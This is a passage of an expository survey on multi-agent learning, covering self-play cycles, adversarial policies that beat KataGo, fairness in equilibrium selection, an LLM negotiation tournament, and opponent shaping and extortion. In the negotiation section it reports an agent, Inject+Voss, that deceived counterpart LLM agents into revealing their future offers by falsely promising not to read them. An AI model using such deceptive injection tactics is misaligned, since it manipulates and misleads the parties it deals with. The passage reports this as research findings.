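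Critics asked why the policies had to be frozen. A player that keeps learning may not need to randomise, because it can change its behaviour as soon as the opponent starts to exploit it. Littman had already answered in 1994 that an opponent could deceive such a player by leading it to learn a poor policy and then exploiting it. In the retrospective, he grants that separating training from testing is awkward but still thinks it reasonable to want a finished policy that plays well without further learning. He also concedes that if a training opponent avoids parts of the game, minimax-Q can be left with no experience of them and play very badly when a new opponent uses those parts.

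### Why learners circle the equilibrium

The QQ policy came from training two Q-learners against each other. Garrido-Merchán points out that this case cannot be reduced to a single-agent problem because both policies keep changing. In zero-sum games, agents that learn simultaneously can keep adapting to each other indefinitely.

Matching pennies is the simplest example. Two players each show heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if the coins match, and B wins 1 from A if they differ. Let p and q be the probabilities with which A and B show heads. When both mostly show heads, B gains by moving towards tails. A then follows to tails, B returns to heads, A follows again, and so on. If each player adjusts its probability at a rate proportional to what it would gain, then for some constant c

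dp/dt = c(q − ½) and dq/dt = −c(p − ½).

Under these equations, (p − ½)² + (q − ½)² never changes, so a pair of learners that starts fairly near the equilibrium at (½, ½) circles it without getting closer. Over each full lap, p and q both average exactly ½.

In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved that this behaviour is widespread. They studied a family of learning rules in which a player tracks how much each action would have earned so far and favours the best ones, with a penalty term that keeps the choice from becoming too lopsided. In continuous time, if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds even if the players use different penalty terms.

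The averages still converge because these rules have vanishing regret. A player's regret is the difference between the average reward of the best fixed policy in hindsight and the average reward it actually earned. Let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' average policies and U be A's average reward. If both players have regret of at most ε, then

max_x u(x, ȳ) − ε ≤ U ≤ min_y u(x̄, y) + ε.

The left-hand side is at least v − ε, because B has no policy that keeps A's best reply below v. So min_y u(x̄, y) is at least v − 2ε, which means A's average policy has exploitability at most 2ε. The same argument applies to B. As training continues, regret tends to zero and the average policies approach the minimax guarantee, although the policies at any given moment may be easy to beat.

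Averaging the policies of large neural networks is awkward, so designers often average the networks' parameters instead. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) uses this method for a two-player strategy game in which much of the map is hidden. A network with a running average of the parameters consistently played better than one with the latest parameters, and the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The proof above doesn't cover this method, because a network with averaged parameters does not generally play the average policy.

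### StarCraft, Go and Stratego

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the video game StarCraft II, used a more elaborate defence against cycles. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues started from fictitious self-play, in which each new policy is a best response to a uniform mixture of all earlier ones. In two-player zero-sum games, that mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium. They replaced the uniform mixture with a league of three kinds of agent. The main agents, the ones intended for use, trained against themselves and past players, and played more games against the opponents that beat them most often. Main exploiters trained only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

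In a simplified version of the game, adding the main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, from 1540 to 1693. Adding the league exploiters raised it to 1824. Agents trained by plain self-play also reached a high rating but lost more often to their own earlier versions. After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. It played anonymously on a public server, so opponents had little chance to study it, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the games did not directly measure how exploitable it would be if opponents could play it repeatedly.

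In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in Go with a method much like Littman's. They froze KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time, and trained adversaries to beat it, with less than 14% of the computing power it took to train KataGo. Their best adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and fail to detect that the whole ring is about to be captured. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

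KataGo learned by self-play, which in idealised form converges to an unexploitable policy. But games against copies of itself do not cover every position that a different opponent can create. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them. Training KataGo on examples of the attack cut the original adversary's win rate to 0%, but further training of the adversary raised it to 92%. After nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, a new adversary trained with under 5% of the defender's training compute still won 81% of games at a moderate search setting. The third defence, a different type of neural network, had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program has little incentive to explore unusual positions when its opponent chooses moves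 the same way.

Hidden information makes randomisation necessary again. In Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, an opponent can easily exploit a predictable arrangement or bluff. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called Ataraxos, which was trained for a few thousand dollars. The training method damped the cycles of self-play by matching the size of each policy update to the strength of a regularisation term, both of which started large and shrank over time. Ataraxos then played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. He knew that its strategy would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games and earned a bonus for each win. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four.

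That is good evidence against weaknesses an expert can find in 20 games, but weaker evidence about exploitability, since KataGo could also beat professionals and still lost to an adversary trained specifically against it.

In all these games, preparing for the worst opponent makes sense because the opponent gains exactly what the agent loses. That reason weakens when a third player joins, as in Diplomacy, and can disappear when the players' interests partly agree. Littman recalls that in 1994 he expected to have a method for games without opposed rewards by the next deadline, but later came to doubt whether such games can be meaningfully solved. At the doorway, a collision hurts both robots equally. A robot that still treated the other as an enemy would go with probability 1/14, which guarantees it an expected reward of about 0.21. If both robots did this, they would both wait 86% of the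 time and average 0.21 each, although either order of passing would give each of them at least 1.

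## Two robots at a doorway: agents that want different agreements

The interests of the two robots at the doorway overlap more than those of the soccer players. Both robots do better if either one passes than if they collide or neither moves. They disagree only about who goes first, because the robot that goes first gets a reward of 3 and the other gets 1.

### Three equilibria

The game has two orderly equilibria, in which one robot goes and the other waits, and a randomised one, in which each goes with probability 3/14. In the randomised equilibrium, the robots collide in 4.6% of encounters and each has an expected reward of only 3/14, far less than even the robot that goes second receives in an orderly equilibrium.

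Robots that learn together are unlikely to stay at the randomised equilibrium. Suppose each adjusts its probability of going, p for A and q for B, at a rate proportional to what it would gain, as in matching pennies. A's expected reward changes with p at a rate of 3 − 14q, and B's changes with q at a rate of 3 − 14p, so

dp/dt = c(3 − 14q) and dq/dt = c(3 − 14p),

and subtracting the second equation from the first gives d(p − q)/dt = 14c(p − q). Any difference between the robots grows until the one that started out more likely to go always goes and the other always waits. These learners settle down instead of circling, but the accident of their starting points decides which of them gets the 3.

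Separate training is more dangerous. Suppose each robot's maker trains a pair of robots in simulation and then installs only the policy for its own robot. If each maker keeps a run in which its own robot learned to go first, both robots go and each gets −10, because their policies come from different Nash equilibria. If the makers instead keep whichever run they happen to get, the four combinations of policies are equally likely, and each robot averages (3 + 1 − 10 + 0)/4 = −1.5.

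### A traffic light

A traffic light at the doorway solves this problem. Before each encounter, it shows green to one robot, chosen at random, and red to the other. If the other robot obeys, a robot that sees green earns 3 by going and 0 by waiting, and a robot that sees red earns 1 by waiting and −10 by going. Neither robot gains by disobeying, and when both obey, each earns an average of (3 + 1)/2 = 2 per encounter.

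The light creates a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Aumann introduced in 1974. Let D be a probability distribution over joint actions. A signal draws a joint action from D and tells each agent only its own part. D is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent i, every recommended action a and every alternative a′,

Σ D(a, a₋ᵢ) [Rᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ. In other words, an agent that hears its recommendation and works out what the others have probably been told cannot gain by doing something else. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, with a signal that draws each agent's action independently.

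The doorway light could be public, but in some other games each agent must see only its own instruction. In the game of Chicken from the first section, both drivers get 6 if both leave the course, and a driver who stays while the other leaves gets 7 to the other's 2. Suppose a signal tells both to leave half of the time, and otherwise tells one of them, chosen at random, to stay and the other to leave. A driver who is told to leave knows that the other has also been told to leave with probability 2/3. Obeying earns an average of (2 × 6 + 2)/3 ≈ 4.67, and staying earns the same, (2 × 7 + 0)/3. So the drivers have no reason to disobey, and each averages 5.25, compared with about 4.7 in the randomised Nash equilibrium. If the signal were public, both drivers would know when both had been told to leave, and both would stay.

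A shared signal prevents collisions, but someone still has to choose how often it favours each robot. A light that favours A nine times in ten is also a correlated equilibrium, with average rewards of 2.8 for A and 1.2 for B. Changing the odds can split the total reward of 4 in any way from (3, 1) to (1, 3), and neither robot can gain by ignoring the light at any of these splits.

### What counts as a fair division

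A fair coin is an obvious choice at the doorway because the game is symmetric. In an asymmetric game, reasonable standards of fairness support different agreements. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two agents each choose B or S. Their payoffs are (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and (0, 0) if they choose differently. Both agreements are Nash equilibria and Pareto optimal.

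If the agents can also agree to a lottery that gives (4, 1) with probability t and (2, 2) otherwise, their expected rewards are 2 + 2t and 2 − t. Four well-known criteria then select three different outcomes.

| Criterion | Rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Maximise the sum, 4 + t | (4, 1) |
| Egalitarian | Maximise the smaller reward, 2 − t | (2, 2) |
| Nash bargaining solution | Maximise the product of the gains over disagreement, (2 + 2t)(2 − t) | (3, 1.5) |
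| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | Give both agents the same fraction of their largest possible gain | (3, 1.5) |

The product is 4 at either end and peaks at 4.5 when t = ½. For the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the largest possible gains are 4 and 2, so the first agent must gain twice as much as the second. This also happens at t = ½.

All four criteria choose Pareto optimal outcomes and are impartial, meaning that swapping the agents' labels only swaps their rewards. They differ in their other axioms.

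The utilitarian criterion depends on the scale of each agent's rewards, as in the doorway example, and so does the egalitarian criterion. If the second agent's rewards double, the agreements become (4, 2) and (2, 4), and the egalitarian criterion switches to an even lottery between them. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions choose the even lottery both before and after the doubling, because they are invariant to scale. This is an advantage if nobody can say how a point for one agent compares with a point for the other, but it is a drawback if that comparison is known, because these solutions don't use it.

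Nash's solution also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that removing options other than the solution leaves the solution unchanged. If the agents can no longer reach any lottery that gives the first agent more than 3, the Nash solution stays at (3, 1.5). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (2.57, 1.71), because the first agent's largest possible gain has fallen from 4 to 3.

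Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced that axiom with a form of monotonicity: if the options improve for one agent and the other agent's largest possible gain stays the same, the first agent should not end up with less. Nash's solution can violate this. If (4, 1) improves to (4, 1.4), Nash's solution picks the improved agreement, and the second agent's reward drops from 1.5 to 1.4 even though the change favoured that agent. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the second agent's reward rises to about 1.63.

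Both solutions depend on what each agent gets if they fail to agree. If the first agent could get 1 without an agreement, the Nash solution would move from (3, 1.5) to (3.5, 1.25). An agent can therefore gain by improving its alternative to an agreement, even if it never uses that alternative. The utilitarian choice would not change.

### Normative disagreement

A designer can defend any of these criteria, and designers working separately may choose different ones. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when agents trained separately, each to cooperate by some reasonable standard, cannot cooperate with each other. In their game, an agent trained to maximise the sum plays B, and an agent trained to limit inequality plays S. Both get 0, which is worse for each than either agreement.

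They tested two learning methods in four repeated games. With LOLA, each learner accounts for how its update will change the other's next update. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat trains a cooperative policy, which maximises a chosen welfare function, and a punishment policy. The agent follows the cooperative policy until it detects a defection. One version maximised the sum of the returns, and another subtracted a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards.

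Two of the games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a grid game in which players collect coins, have only one obvious way to cooperate. The other two, the B-or-S game and a lopsided coin game, have more than one. In the lopsided game, players can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, which gives the highest total reward but benefits one player more. A player can also collect a coin of its own colour by itself, and under a standard that includes equality, the disadvantaged player may do so occasionally.

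In the games with one obvious form of cooperation, agents from separate runs generally cooperated. In the lopsided games, cross-play scores fell slightly when both agents had the same standard and mostly fell much further when their standards differed. LOLA in the lopsided coin game was an exception, because nearly all its runs learned similar, fairly equal policies.

The failures had two causes. In the B-or-S game, the tit-for-tat agents kept mismatching because they did not treat a different choice as defection and had no other way to respond to it. In the coin game, they mistook the other agent's attempt at equality for defection and punished it.

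Stastny and colleagues propose giving an agent a set of acceptable standards instead of one. If the other agent seems to be following another standard in the set, the first agent picks again at random, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. The table shows the results in the lopsided coin game, where a score of 1 is the best possible by at least one of the standards.

| First agent's standards | Second agent: sum | Second agent: equality | Second agent: both |
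|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst score, 0.12, rises to 0.69 or 0.91 when one of the two agents becomes flexible. Different standards do not always clash. When the agents in the two seats swap standards, the score is 0.92, presumably because each agent then holds the standard that favours the other.

The drawback of accepting both standards is that an agent ends up following the equality standard whenever its partner insists on it. Designers therefore face the doorway problem again, where insisting is like going and accommodating is like waiting. Each designer would like their own agent to insist and the other's to accommodate, but if both insist, the agents fail.

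This trade-off does not depend on the algorithm. If the second agent plays its part of the (2, 2) equilibrium, the first cannot earn more than 2. If the first agent plays its part of (4, 1), the second cannot earn more than 1. So even with perfect communication, two agents that each hold to their preferred equilibrium get at most 2 and 1, and neither does better than it would under the agreement it likes less. To do better against stubborn partners, an agent has to depart from its equilibrium policy, and other agents can exploit that.

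The experiments also assume that each agent knows the other's rewards. In practice, an owner could gain by misreporting their agent's rewards, and then even a shared standard would give the wrong answer.

### Steering learners towards a good equilibrium

Once a designer has chosen a criterion, the learning agents still have to reach the equilibrium it favours, and ordinary learning does not ensure that they do. An agent's swap regret is the most it could have gained by replacing each of its actions with another throughout its history, for example by playing S every time it played B. If every agent's average swap regret tends to zero, the record of their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. This is because, if a past round were picked at random and each agent were told only its own action from that round, low swap regret would mean that no agent could gain much by playing something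 else. The weaker regret from the soccer section, which considers only fixed replacement policies, does not guarantee this. Garrido-Merchán cautions that researchers often credit self-play with reaching correlated equilibria when it reaches only a looser, "coarse" kind.

Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phi-Actor-Critic* that low swap regret still leaves a "selection gap", because it is compatible with both good and bad equilibria. Their algorithm uses a neural network to estimate each agent's swap regret, and maximises the sum of the agents' returns while keeping that regret below a limit. The limit keeps the agents near an equilibrium, and maximising the sum favours equilibria with a higher total return.

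That method trains all the agents together. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026), the agents choose an equilibrium without revealing their rewards. They try joint policies at random, and after each one, every agent broadcasts one bit, "content" or "discontent". An agent that could gain by switching always signals discontent. Otherwise it signals content with probability ξ^(Cᵢ − Uᵢ), where Uᵢ is its return, Cᵢ is an upper limit on that return and ξ is between 0 and 1. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that every agent signals content. The exponents add, so this happens most often at the equilibrium with the highest total return.

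In the B-or-S game with ξ = ½ and both limits set to 4, both agents signal content with probability 1 × 1/8 = 1/8 at (4, 1) and 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 at (2, 2), so after enough trials they commit to (4, 1). If the designer replaces returns with their logarithms, the procedure favours the agreement with the highest product of returns, and the two agreements tie because both products are 4. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) tests similar dynamics on a seven-agent game, with both raw and logarithmic returns. That game has three deterministic equilibria with different levels of welfare, and the joint action with the highest welfare is not one of them. The method assumes that agents signal honestly, but in the B-or-S game the second agent could secure (2, 2) by always signalling discontent at (4, 1).

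*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) adapts older learning rules for one-step games. Under these rules, agents occasionally make mistakes, and only some equilibria survive as mistakes become rare. The method applies such a rule in each state, using the estimated long-term values as payoffs. Zhang and colleagues describe the selected equilibria as Pareto optimal, but they mean that these equilibria have the highest sum of values across agents, a much stronger condition than the usual one.

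A mediator can also pay agents to follow its recommendations. In Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, the mediator does not know the agents' rewards and sees only the outcome of each round. It learns the relevant differences in reward from how the agents react to payments, then steers them towards the correlated equilibrium it prefers. The average payment per round tends to zero, which is possible because agents have little reason to leave an equilibrium once the others follow it. The bound on the average payment after T rounds shrinks slowly, in proportion to T^(−1/8) if we ignore logarithmic factors, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

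*A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) notes that steering with incentives requires a mediator with the authority to change the agents' payoffs. A company that owns every robot in a warehouse has that authority. Two companies whose robots meet at a doorway would first have to agree on a mediator and on what it should maximise, but they lack that kind of agreement.

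### A negotiation tournament

Agents that use language can try to reach an agreement by talking. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a tournament to see which negotiating strategies work best. The study has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (MIT Sloan, 2026). The 278 participants wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agents held 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each of 197 agents met every other agent twice, once in each role, in three scenarios: the sale of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract.

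The chair sale resembles the doorway. A store sells similar chairs for $120 and would buy this one for $40, so both sides gain from any price in between, but each extra dollar the seller gets comes from the buyer. The contracts cover several issues that the two sides value differently, so the parties can increase their combined gain by trading concessions.

Vaccaro and colleagues scored the agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the total value they created with the other side, how their counterparts rated the experience, and how few messages they needed. An agent that failed to reach a deal got nothing in the chair sale and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the contract negotiations.

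About a third of the negotiations in the final round ended without a deal. In the chair sale, 32% did, and each failure wasted $80 of possible gains. Some agreements weren't sensible either, such as one transcript in which the buyer paid $126 for the chair, more than the store's price. These rates come from a small model following amateur instructions, so they are weak evidence of what current models would do.

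Vaccaro and colleagues also had GPT-4.5 rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Across all negotiations, warm agents earned more points, claimed more value and got better ratings. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than submissive ones. So warm agents did well because they reached more deals, while dominant agents got better terms but reached fewer deals. These are correlations, so other features of the warm prompts may explain part of the difference.

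No single strategy led on every measure. NegoMate, which scored the most points in the contract negotiations, wrote a private analysis of both sides' priorities before making offers. It came second in its counterparts' ratings and third in the value it created. Inject+Voss came second in value claimed. It asked its opponents to list their future offers, assured them that it would not see the list, and then took the best one. Its counterparts rated it in the bottom 12% of agents. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that an agent that reasoned step by step before making offers won the overall prize, but that result depends on how the organisers combined the criteria.

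The rankings also depend on the opponents. Inject+Voss did well because many agents in the tournament complied with its request, and it would lose its advantage against agents that refused. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other treats it.

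## Shared apples and a polluted river: when each agent's best choice leaves all worse off

A robot at the doorway needs to know what the other robot will do to choose well. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent instead has an action that is best whatever the other does, but both do badly when they both take it. The agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A's reward is listed first.

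| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore dominant for A and, by symmetry, for B. Both then get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto optimal.

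A better learning algorithm does not help, since it only finds the dominant action sooner. A signal like the traffic light does not help either, because an agent told to cooperate always gains by disobeying. A designer who owned both agents could reward each with the sum of the two rewards, and they would cooperate for a total of 6. This option is not available when the agents have different owners.

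### Retaliation and the folk theorem

Now suppose the same two agents play this game again and again, with discount factor γ, and can remember earlier rounds. Each could cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. If both follow this policy, each earns 3 per round, for a return of 3/(1 − γ). An agent that breaks the peace gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a return of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

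3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ),

which simplifies to γ ≥ ½. With γ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. With γ = 0.3, they are worth about 4.3 and 5.4, so the threat of retaliation is too weak. The threat is credible, because once both agents defect permanently, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

Tit-for-tat, a more forgiving policy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's last action. It requires more patient agents, with γ of at least 2/3, because an opponent can alternate between defecting and cooperating and collect 5 every other round.

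A single agent in a Markov decision process can act optimally without memory, but cooperation in this repeated game depends on it. The game has only one state, so a stationary policy cannot react to what the other agent did. Fink's theorem guarantees that a stationary equilibrium exists, and in this game the only one is permanent mutual defection.

Retaliation can also support many other outcomes. According to the folk theorem, if agents are patient enough, any combination of average rewards that the game can produce is an equilibrium outcome of the repeated game, provided each agent gets more than its minimax value. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the minimax value is 1, agents can sustain such a combination by following a schedule of joint actions that produces those averages and defecting permanently if anyone departs from it.

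For example, if B cooperates in every round and A defects in every second one, A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. This is an equilibrium whenever γ is above about 0.85, because B would get only 1 per round after cooperation broke down. Other schedules give A any average from just above 1 to just below 4.33. Repetition therefore adds a continuum of equilibria without removing the bad one, and the agents rank many of them in opposite order, as the robots did at the doorway. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, note that most games of any complexity have infinitely many equilibria, which can be arbitrarily bad.

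Learners that each pursue their own reward tend to reach the bad equilibrium. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent got −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 0 and its partner −3. Permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation in this version too when γ is at least ½, and γ was 0.96. Ordinary learners still averaged −1.98 per round, almost complete defection. Early in training, an agent's behaviour barely depends on what its partner did before, so its partner learns that defecting brings a higher reward. Once both have learned this, an agent that cooperates alone only lowers its own reward.

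### Gathering and Wolfpack

In most real dilemmas, cooperating takes many steps, and agents have to learn how to do it. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when agents learn how to cooperate or defect while also learning which to do.

Write R for an agent's reward when both cooperate and P for its reward when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if

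- R > P and R > S
- 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation beats taking turns to exploit each other
- T > R (greed), P > S (fear), or both.

In the prisoner's dilemma, players have two motives to defect, greed and fear. In Chicken they have only greed, and in the stag hunt only fear. Leibo and colleagues call a Markov game a sequential social dilemma if it has some cooperative and some defecting policies whose long-run returns satisfy the same inequalities.

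In the Gathering game designed by Leibo and colleagues, two players collect apples on a grid for a reward of 1 each. An apple grows back some time after a player takes it. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player that is hit twice leaves the game for a while. Hitting the other player earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a player stayed out. The players were independent learners, each with its own neural network.

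After 40 million training steps, players used the beam often where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for a long time. They used it much less where apples were plentiful and a hit removed the rival only briefly. A player gains nothing by removing its rival when apples grow back faster than it can collect them.

To find out what kind of dilemma this was, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful policies from the gentlest settings and aggressive ones from the harshest, paired them in every setting, and recorded the returns. Most of the social dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas. A player that shoots a peaceful rival gets all the apples for a time. If both players shoot, they take turns being absent, so each still gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets that time.

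In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are within it. The wolves hunted together more often when the radius or the bonus for a joint capture was larger. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Many settings of Wolfpack also produced a prisoner's dilemma, but larger neural networks made players more cooperative in Wolfpack and more aggressive in Gathering, a difference that a payoff table would not show. Leibo and colleagues attribute it to which behaviors are harder to learn. Aiming a beam at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone.

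More patient learners defected more in both games. In Gathering, the likely reason is that shooting a rival brings more reward only later, when the shooter has the apples to itself. This result does not contradict the folk theorem, in which patience helps cooperation when agents can punish past behaviour, because these players chose their actions from their current view alone, with no memory of earlier attacks. The experiment is therefore good evidence about independent learners without memory but weak evidence about agents that can retaliate.

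### Learning that anticipates the other learner

An ordinary learner adjusts its policy as if the other agent's policy were fixed. Foerster and colleagues dropped this assumption in LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Stastny and colleagues later used in their tests of normative disagreement. Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V¹ and V² their expected returns. Let ∇₁ be the gradient with respect to θ¹, the direction of change in θ¹ that raises a quantity fastest, and let ∇₂ be the same for θ².

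An ordinary learner adds δ∇₁V¹ to θ¹, where δ is a step size. LOLA assumes that the opponent will take an ordinary learning step of its own, Δθ² = η∇₂V², and tries to increase agent 1's return after that step. For small steps,

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹.

Substituting the opponent's step and differentiating with respect to θ¹ gives the LOLA update,

δ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V².

The extra term combines ∇₂V¹, which measures how changes in the opponent's policy affect agent 1's return, with ∇₁∇₂V², which measures how changes in agent 1's policy alter the direction in which the opponent learns. The term moves agent 1 towards policies under which the opponent increases its own return by learning behaviour that benefits agent 1.

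The prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section shows why this requires repetition. If A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q in a single round, B's expected reward is 1 + 4p − q − pq. Its slope in q is −1 − p, so the more A cooperates, the more B gains by defecting. LOLA's extra term therefore pushes A further towards defection. In the repeated game, A can make its behaviour depend on B's. If A plays tit-for-tat and B cooperates with probability q in every round, B's average reward is 1 + 3q − q², which rises steadily from 1 at q = 0 to 3 at q = 1, so an ordinary learner in B's place would learn to cooperate.

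Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with about 21% for ordinary learners. The table gives each agent's average reward per round when different learners play each other, with the row agent's reward first.

| | Ordinary learner | LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

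This table can be read as a game between two designers who each choose a learning rule. LOLA is the dominant choice, and when both designers choose it, both agents do almost as well as they would with full cooperation. A more elaborate version, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, did worse against LOLA (−1.17) than LOLA did. LOLA also stopped the circling in repeated matching pennies and reached the equilibrium in nearly 99% of cases.

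Cooperation was less complete in the Coin Game, where two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Every coin is worth 1 point to the agent that takes it, but an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time if they could read the opponent's parameters, and about 60% if they had to estimate its policy from its behaviour, as agents from competing companies usually would.

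When two LOLA agents meet, each also wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner that will adapt to it. *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant" and notes that LOLA can leave joint policies where ordinary learners would stably settle, because its extra term need not be zero there. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces the failures to agents that press ahead because each expects the other to give way, like two robots that both enter the doorway. Its remedy restores a part of the derivative that Foerster and colleagues had dropped, which reflects how ∇₂V¹ changes with θ¹.

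A later method, Advantage Alignment, needs neither second derivatives nor a model of the opponent's learning step. An action's advantage is the difference between its expected return and the average return of the agent's policy in the same state. Let Aⁱ_t be the advantage for agent i of the joint action taken at time t. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains, the method replaces Aⁱ_t in a standard learning algorithm with

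Aⁱ_t + βγ Σ_{j≠i} (Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} Aⁱ_k) Aʲ_t,

where β sets the strength of the effect. The inner sum is positive if recent play has gone better than expected for agent i, and the formula then favours actions that benefit the other agents. If recent play has gone badly, it favours actions that hurt them. This is a form of reciprocity that works with more than two agents and with continuous actions, though agent i still needs estimates of the others' advantages.

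### Extortion

An agent that can influence how others learn may use this ability to take most of the gains. In 2012, Press and Dyson discovered policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that do so systematically. Suppose A cooperates with the following probabilities, depending on the previous round:

- 11/13 if both cooperated
- 1/2 if only A cooperated
- 7/26 if only B cooperated
- 0 if both defected.

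Whatever B does, A's average reward exceeds 1 by three times as much as B's does. B's best response is to cooperate in every round, which gives B an average of about 1.91 and A about 3.73. B gains, since permanent defection would give it only 1, but A gets three quarters of the joint gain. If both agents use this policy, they eventually defect in the same round, and then both defect forever.

Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents learn extortion on their own. In their setup, a learning-aware agent plays a long series of games against an ordinary learner that updates its policy between games. The learning-aware agent observes the whole series and maximises its total reward across all the games, so it can accept a loss now to change how its partner plays later. If the partner's learning rule is fixed, this is a single-agent problem that standard methods can solve.

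*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes methods of this kind from LOLA, which is short-sighted because it computes the effect of only one opponent update. According to Meulemans and colleagues, M-FOS, an earlier method of this kind, gives too much weight to the current game. Ordinary learners base each update on a batch of many games, so a single action only slightly affects the update, and a method that weights this effect wrongly misses it. Their algorithm, COALA-PG, corrects the weighting. In the same tests, groups trained with COALA-PG learned to cooperate, while groups trained with M-FOS ended up defecting.

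COALA-PG agents that trained only against ordinary learners learned to extort them. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, both became cooperative, because the best response to extortion is to cooperate more. But when all agents were learning-aware from the start, they never escaped mutual defection. None could watch another agent learn, so they couldn't discover that their own behaviour could change another agent's. Cooperation emerged reliably only in mixed groups, where ordinary learners rewarded attempts to influence them and learning-aware agents made extortion unprofitable.

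The same analysis explains when LOLA works. A LOLA agent models its opponent as taking ordinary learning steps from the opponent's current policy. With few steps, the modeled opponent still resembles the real one, and LOLA agents cooperate. With many steps, the modeled opponent becomes an ordinary learner that any agent could exploit, so the LOLA agents try to extort each other and both do badly. When Meulemans and colleagues paired one of these many-step LOLA agents with a new ordinary learner, the LOLA agent extorted it.

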